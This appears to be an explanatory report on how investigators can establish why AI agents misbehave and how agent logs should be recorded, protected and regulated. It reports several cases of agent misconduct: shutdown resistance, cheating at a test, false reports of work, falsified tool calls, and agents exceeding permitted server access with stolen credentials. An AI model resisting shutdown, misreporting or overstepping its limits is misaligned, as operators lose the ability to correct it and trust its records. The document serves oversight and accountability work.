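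Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not eliminate it. The researchers at Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording also worked less well in their test. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put general rules.

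One critic objected to Google DeepMind's word "confusion", arguing that the model understood that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and resisted for that reason unless clearly ordered not to. This explanation fits the results at least as well. The experiments are good evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but they also show that a model may resist shutdown to complete an ordinary task. That motive could be just as dangerous for an operator trying to switch the model off.

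### How many runs are enough?

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a single rerun shows very little. Suppose an agent misbehaves at a rate of $p_1$ in the original situation and $p_2$ after a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, an investigator needs roughly this many runs of each version:

$$n \approx \frac{8\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

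| Original rate | Rate after the change | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | about 40 |
| 65% | 55% | about 380 |
| 65% | 59% | about 1,040 |
| 5% | 2% | about 600 |

Forty runs would probably reveal the main motive in the investor email, but detecting the effect of moving the company to Sweden would take about a thousand. Investigators who test many changes need even more runs, because with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, 20 changes that do nothing will produce one apparent effect on average.

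Even a result of no shutdown resistance in 1,000 runs has a margin of error. If Gemini's true rate of resistance were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of getting that result. A 0.3% rate would matter to a company that runs millions of agents.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts and collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two variables. Simple tests like these are cheap, at about $1 to $2 for a whole investigation, but rerunning an agent that works for hours with many tools would cost far more. Investigators would also need access to the same model, which METR lacked in the Hugging Face case.

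### Reading a model's internal activity

A model turns each word of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have built tools that translate these numbers into descriptions or search them for known patterns. In principle, such tools could reveal a motive that the model never wrote down.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of the tools to examine the model's activations, but they did no better than those that had only the transcript. This held for both models they studied and for predictors from three companies.

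The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly gave a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden habit. They may be better at finding a planted habit than at explaining ordinary behaviour.

A simpler tool, called a probe, learns to distinguish the activations in honest runs from those in deceptive ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that had given false or misleading reports of their work. The probes could tell the two kinds of run apart, but they missed many deceptive runs when the researchers allowed very few false alarms, as an investigator checking millions of honest runs would have to. Even a reliable probe would only help to show that a report was deceptive, not what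 the agent hoped to gain.

The probabilities a model gives to possible next words can also show that it was leaning towards cheating before it wrote about it. In the number-guessing test, Kimi K2 Thinking usually mentioned cheating only near the end of its opening reasoning. *Why did my model do that?* measured how likely the model was to write "But maybe we can cheat" after each earlier paragraph. In some runs this probability rose within the first ten paragraphs, and the model went on to cheat in about 80% of those. In the rest it fell early, and the model rarely cheated. Only someone with the right access to the model can make this measurement.

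### Which motives can investigators establish?

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the act | The agent had considered a fact, a rule or a plan | Whether that caused the act |
| Explanation given afterwards | How the agent accounts for its conduct | Whether it had that reason at the time |
| Report that contradicts the actions | The report was false | Whether the agent meant to mislead |
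| Reruns with one change | An instruction, incentive or belief makes the act more or less likely | What tipped the balance in the original run |
| Internal activity | The model was processing an idea or leaning towards an act | Whether the idea caused the act |

Written reasoning is better evidence of what an agent knew than of why it acted. When one of OpenAI's agents wrote that it had permission to attack only the target server, that was strong evidence that it had considered the limit. Its stated reason for exceeding it needs support from its behaviour or from reruns. *Model Incrimination* similarly relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody can directly observe a model's true motive.

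Suppose Firm A's trader were an AI agent that wrote, "Offer 4,500 shares to push the price down, then cancel." That sentence would be strong evidence, and an investigator could test the motive it states by telling copies of the agent that other traders cannot see their offers. If the copies stopped making the large offer but still bid for 200 shares, the experiment would support that motive. If they still made the large offer, the investigator would have to look for another reason.

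## What should the logs of AI agents record, and who should keep them?

Investigators can read an AI agent's reasoning or rerun the agent with one instruction changed, but both methods need a record of the original run, and that record often has gaps. OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs whenever it starts, and METR had to estimate when OpenAI's agents took most of their actions. Market regulators faced similar gaps in 2010 and wrote rules to close them. Five requirements carry over to agents fairly directly: a lasting identity, a link from each action to its trigger, a reliable sequence, a record of which version was running, and logs kept longer than misconduct usually takes to discover.

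### Five requirements from the markets

On US futures exchanges, every order carries a label for the person or team responsible. An AI agent, however, may act through a long chain of delegation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which uses a tool that calls a third. Existing access systems usually record only the most recent caller. An investigator then has the same problem SEC staff had in 2010, when exchange records named the broker but not the customer. The log should therefore list the whole chain for each action, beginning with the person or company that started it.

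A workable rule would give each run of an agent its own identifier and tie it to a lasting identifier for the operator, just as an order has one number and the customer another. A permanent label for every agent would be harder to arrange, because software can create an agent for one small task and delete it a minute later. Agents can't be left to name themselves, since any agent on OpenAI's message board could post under any name. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that they came from the agent. The signature identifies the product but not the customer who asked for the action.

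*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a log that links each action to the request behind it and keeps the reasoning in between. Its sample code records the time, session and function name, but not the request or the function's inputs. The code is only a sketch, but it shows how easily a log can omit information that its specification requires.

The links should include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Before sending it, the agent had tried to send a different email, a policy check had blocked it, and a person had approved a reworded version. A log that showed only the query and the sent email would look normal. An investigator would need the blocked draft to judge whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

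A single agent doesn't need an accurate clock if its log entries are numbered. Agents on different machines sometimes don't need one either. If agent B's log shows that it received message 417 from agent A, everything B did next came after A sent the message, whatever their clocks showed. For other events, clocks accurate to within a second would probably be enough, since a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. That is 20 times looser than the US limit for brokers' electronic orders, but still far more accurate than METR's estimates.

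Explaining Knight Capital's losses required knowing that one server ran different code from the others. An agent's log should therefore identify the model, settings, instructions, saved memories and tools in use at each step, because anyone who reruns the agent will need them. Anything the agent downloads while it works needs more care, because it might change at its source before anyone investigates. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and its add-ons and found one add-on that told the agent to download a script and run it immediately. In such a case, the log needs a copy of the script as well as the command and the web address.

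Retention periods usually run from the date of each entry, so the record that explains misconduct can be deleted before the record of the misconduct itself. Suppose the shop owner's agent saved the harmful memory entry ten days before it emailed her customer list, and she found out three weeks after the email. If her software deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, she would still have the record of the email but not the older transcript that explained it. A better rule would keep a session's transcript for as long as the agent uses any memory saved in that session, and for a fixed period after that. That period should probably be years for an agent that handles money or other people's data, since cases like Navinder Sarao's can take years to bring.

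### Recorded, but in enough detail?

Nian and colleagues propose measuring separately whether a log includes an action and whether it gives enough detail to reconstruct that action. In their example, a log includes every query an agent makes to a database but leaves out what the agent asked for and what data came back, so nobody can reconstruct the queries.

They call the first measure the action coverage rate and the second record fidelity. In simplified notation,

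$$\text{coverage} = \frac{r}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of relevant actions the agent took, $r$ is how many of them appear in the log, $n_i$ is the number of details needed to reconstruct action $i$, and $k_i$ is how many of those details the log preserves.

Suppose an agent makes ten database queries, and reconstructing each one requires four details: the time, the caller, the query and the data returned. The table compares two invented logs.

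| Log | What it contains | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten queries, with only the time and caller | 100% | 50% |
| B | Six of the queries, with all four details | 60% | 100% |

If a customer asks whether the agent read her file, log B is enough to answer for six of the ten queries, and log A for none. Log A would be more useful to someone who only wanted to know how often the agent used the database.

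A log can score high on both measures and still have a serious gap. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail the log doesn't record, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many events the log contains. For example, a log without approvals cannot show whether the agent asked permission before using a tool. The measures are also averages, so an agent that took 1,000 actions and hid the only harmful one would still have 99.9% coverage.

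Calculating coverage requires knowing what the agent did, which in practice takes a second record. METR had one in the Hugging Face case, where tracing a sample of messages back to the transcripts was in effect a way to estimate coverage for one kind of action.

Nian and colleagues did not score any system on their two measures, and their evidence is indirect and comes from tools they built. One of these, a code scanner, reported 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects, mostly agent tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project can log its inputs well even if it checks them badly. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw,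 it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

Another of their tools is meant to identify which agent wrote each piece of text when the logs are missing. While the agents write, it slightly shifts their choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. In tests with four to six agents, the tool linked 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent. The tool has to be in place before the incident, and it can't recover a query that nobody recorded.

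### A chain of three entries

A complete log is of little use if the person under investigation can quietly edit it. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by giving each entry a code calculated from its contents and from the code before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $c_i$ is its code, and $H$ is a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a short code.

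Suppose a log lists how many customer records an agent sent out on each of three days. In this simplified example, each entry's code is seven times the previous code plus the new number, cut to its last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous code. The last column shows the codes if the second entry were 3 instead of 300.

| Entry | Records sent | Code | Code if the second entry were 3 |
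|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 040 | 040 |
| 2 | 300 | 580 | 283 |
| 3 | 25 | 085 | 006 |

If someone changes 300 to 3 and leaves the codes alone, the second code is wrong. If they correct that code to 283, the third is wrong. They could recalculate every code from the second entry onwards, and the log would then look consistent. The only way to catch them would be to compare the final code, now 006, with a copy of the original, 085, that somebody else has kept. That copy would also show if anyone had deleted the last entry, because the remaining codes would still be correct.

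This calculation is too simple for real use, because changing 300 to 1,300 would produce the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Now suppose the agent sent 300 records but the log recorded 3 from the start. The codes would be 040, 283 and 006, the outside copy would match, and every check would pass. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in their transcripts. A hash chain would have preserved any entry that was already false when the system saved it.

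Digital signatures have the same weakness, because an agent that can use the signing key can sign a false entry. They do let an outsider verify who signed an entry, which is why Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above logs that are only chained. But signing a log after an incident doesn't show whether someone changed it before it was signed.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The program that carries out an agent's tool calls should therefore write the log, using an account that the agent cannot access, and immediately send a copy to another machine. Aegis, a tool that shares some authors with *Auditable Agents*, works partly this way. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. It records the call, its inputs and output, and the decision in a signed hash chain.

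In its developers' tests, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. It blocked all 48 attacks the developers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The tests are small, but the delay is so short compared with a model's reply time that it is a weak reason not to keep such records. Aegis does not record the full chain of delegation, so it only partly meets the requirement on identity.

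Even a log that the agent cannot tamper with may omit most of what the agent does. One tool call can start a script that sends a thousand web requests, but the log would contain only the command that started the script. To see the requests, an investigator would need records from the computer's network traffic or from the websites that received them.

Outsiders can also interfere with a log through the text an agent reads. Li and colleagues warn that content controlled by an attacker can distort an agent's logs and remain in storage, where later sessions may reuse it. An email might contain a line that looks like a log entry. The logging program should store such text separately from its own fields, so that investigators don't mistake it for an entry the system wrote.

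### What law and guidance require so far

The EU's AI Act has explicit rules on logging, but most of them do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These records must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. High-risk systems include AI built into regulated products and stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

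These rules were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table uses the current dates, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also lists. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that the delay covers incident reports about high-risk systems.

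| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Document and report serious incidents | Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |

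Article 12 is much vaguer than the rules for market records. It sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the article does not mention the inputs to a tool call, the version of the instructions or protection against tampering. Technical standards could supply these details, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

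The six-month minimum applies to providers under activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and to organisations that use the systems under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Each is responsible only for the logs it controls, and must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months is much longer than OpenClaw's 24 hours, but a company that kept its logs for only six months could lose the evidence before anyone complained.

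The rules on incidents are stronger. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Even restarting an agent like OpenClaw could destroy the sort of evidence this rule is meant to protect.

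The provider still investigates itself, so the authorities may depend on the evidence it chooses, as METR at first depended on the evidence OpenAI chose. The European Commission had to publish guidance on these reports by August 2025 but released only a draft that September, according to its *AI Act* (2025).

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that if they lack some information at first, they must record that it is missing. Their reports should also cover relevant patterns from monitoring, including near misses. Reporting these patterns could matter a lot for agents, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

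EU law leaves oversight of AI in financial firms partly to their existing supervisors. A bank that uses a high-risk AI system can meet its duty to monitor the system by following financial rules on internal governance. If an AI agent placed orders on a European exchange, MiFID II's rule that each trading algorithm needs its own identifying code would presumably apply to the agent.

Guidance published in July 2026, after researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May, sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. The guidance recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and let users inspect what it did for them. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and set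 up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The guidance covers far more of what an investigator needs than Article 12 does, but it is voluntary and describes its findings as exploratory.

Nian and colleagues suggest that developers also publish an "Auditability Card", which would answer six questions about a product's records. The last is what happens when logs are missing. Buyers could use the cards to compare products before anything goes wrong, although somebody would have to check the answers.

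### Cost, privacy, secrecy and unread logs

Text logs are cheap to store. If each of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts had contained five million words, the whole set would have taken up about 39 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Analysing that much text is expensive, but a company only has to pay for the analysis after a serious incident. Screenshots, video and copies of large files would cost more to keep. Companies that run agents will probably still object to the cost, since brokers have fought for years over the cost of the US market record.

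Privacy is a harder problem because an agent's log may contain its owner's emails, passwords and medical appointments, as well as messages from people who never agreed to use an agent. Nian and colleagues recommend recording selectively, removing sensitive details and encrypting the rest. But they also prove that leaving out one detail can make it impossible to check whether an agent followed a rule, and they acknowledge that they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough evidence.

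Hash codes can reduce the conflict. The operator could keep the log and give an outsider only the codes, which would later show whether an entry had been changed but wouldn't reveal its contents. If the chain is built from a separate code for each entry, the operator can delete a customer's details and keep the code, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Someone could discover a short entry, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility, so the system should add a long random number to each entry before calculating its code. The operator has to delete the random number along with the details.

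Companies also want to protect trade secrets, including their instructions to the model and the model's full reasoning. A law on agents could require companies to keep records but let investigators see them only through a legal demand, to avoid a repeat of the fight over trading firms' source code. Providers that withhold a model's full reasoning from users could keep the original for a court and deposit a cryptographic hash of it elsewhere to show that they had not changed it.

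Logs that nobody reads won't stop an incident. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on its system's warning emails, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after a security alert. A company that wants its logs to prevent harm has to decide in advance which entries raise an alert and who may stop the agent. Even an unread log is useful afterwards to investigators and to an operator who is wrongly accused. A company that blocks dangerous actions still needs logs, because some harmful actions will look safe enough to allow, and investigators will ask about those.

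### No exchange for agents

A share order has to reach an exchange or another trading venue to be executed, and the venue makes a record that the trader cannot edit. Many of an AI agent's actions leave no such record. If an agent deletes a file on its owner's computer, that computer may hold the only evidence. Other actions leave evidence in several places, and nobody sees all of it.

| Possible record keeper | What it sees | Main weakness |
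|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tool calls, results and saved files | May be under investigation and able to edit the log |
| Model's provider | What the model received and wrote | Sees only the results that the agent sends back, and nothing if the model runs on the operator's computer |
| Website or other service | Requests that reached it | Doesn't know the reason, or perhaps that an agent sent them |
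| Independent log keeper | Whatever the operator sends | Cannot tell whether an entry was true when written |

The operator should keep the full log, since nobody else can connect the instructions, actions and results. An independent body should receive the latest hash of the log every few minutes, which would leave little time to rewrite the log unnoticed. Model providers should keep the exact text that the model received, because the operator's software often discards it. Services that the agent uses should store the identifier of the agent's run with each request, so that investigators can match their records to the operator's log, as they match a broker's report to an exchange's.

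This arrangement works only if agents identify themselves. An exchange can reject an order that lacks the required label, but most websites can't reject every unlabelled request, because people send those too. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face and had no reason to add an accurate label. The companies could still match their records using other clues the agents left, but more careful agents might leave none.

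Market records are also easier to check automatically than agent logs. An order has a price, a quantity and a limited set of instructions, and every firm reports them in the same format. An agent, by contrast, can write any email or run any program. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check, such as one requiring a person to approve a payment. Their method does not cover a rule against revealing information that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what the words reveal.

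Regulators could in theory require every operator to send its logs to one database. If the logs came from personal assistants, whoever ran the database would have a detailed account of millions of people's private lives, which would be much more intrusive than a record of their share trades. The alternative is for several organisations to reach a joint finding without any of them holding the complete record, which Nian and colleagues treat as an unsolved research problem.

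Central records are more realistic for particular kinds of action. If an AI agent buys shares in the United States, the order enters the Consolidated Audit Trail like any other, and if it pays a bill, the bank records the payment. Regulators could start by requiring those records to include an agent's identifier. Institutions can already refuse a transaction that lacks the necessary information.
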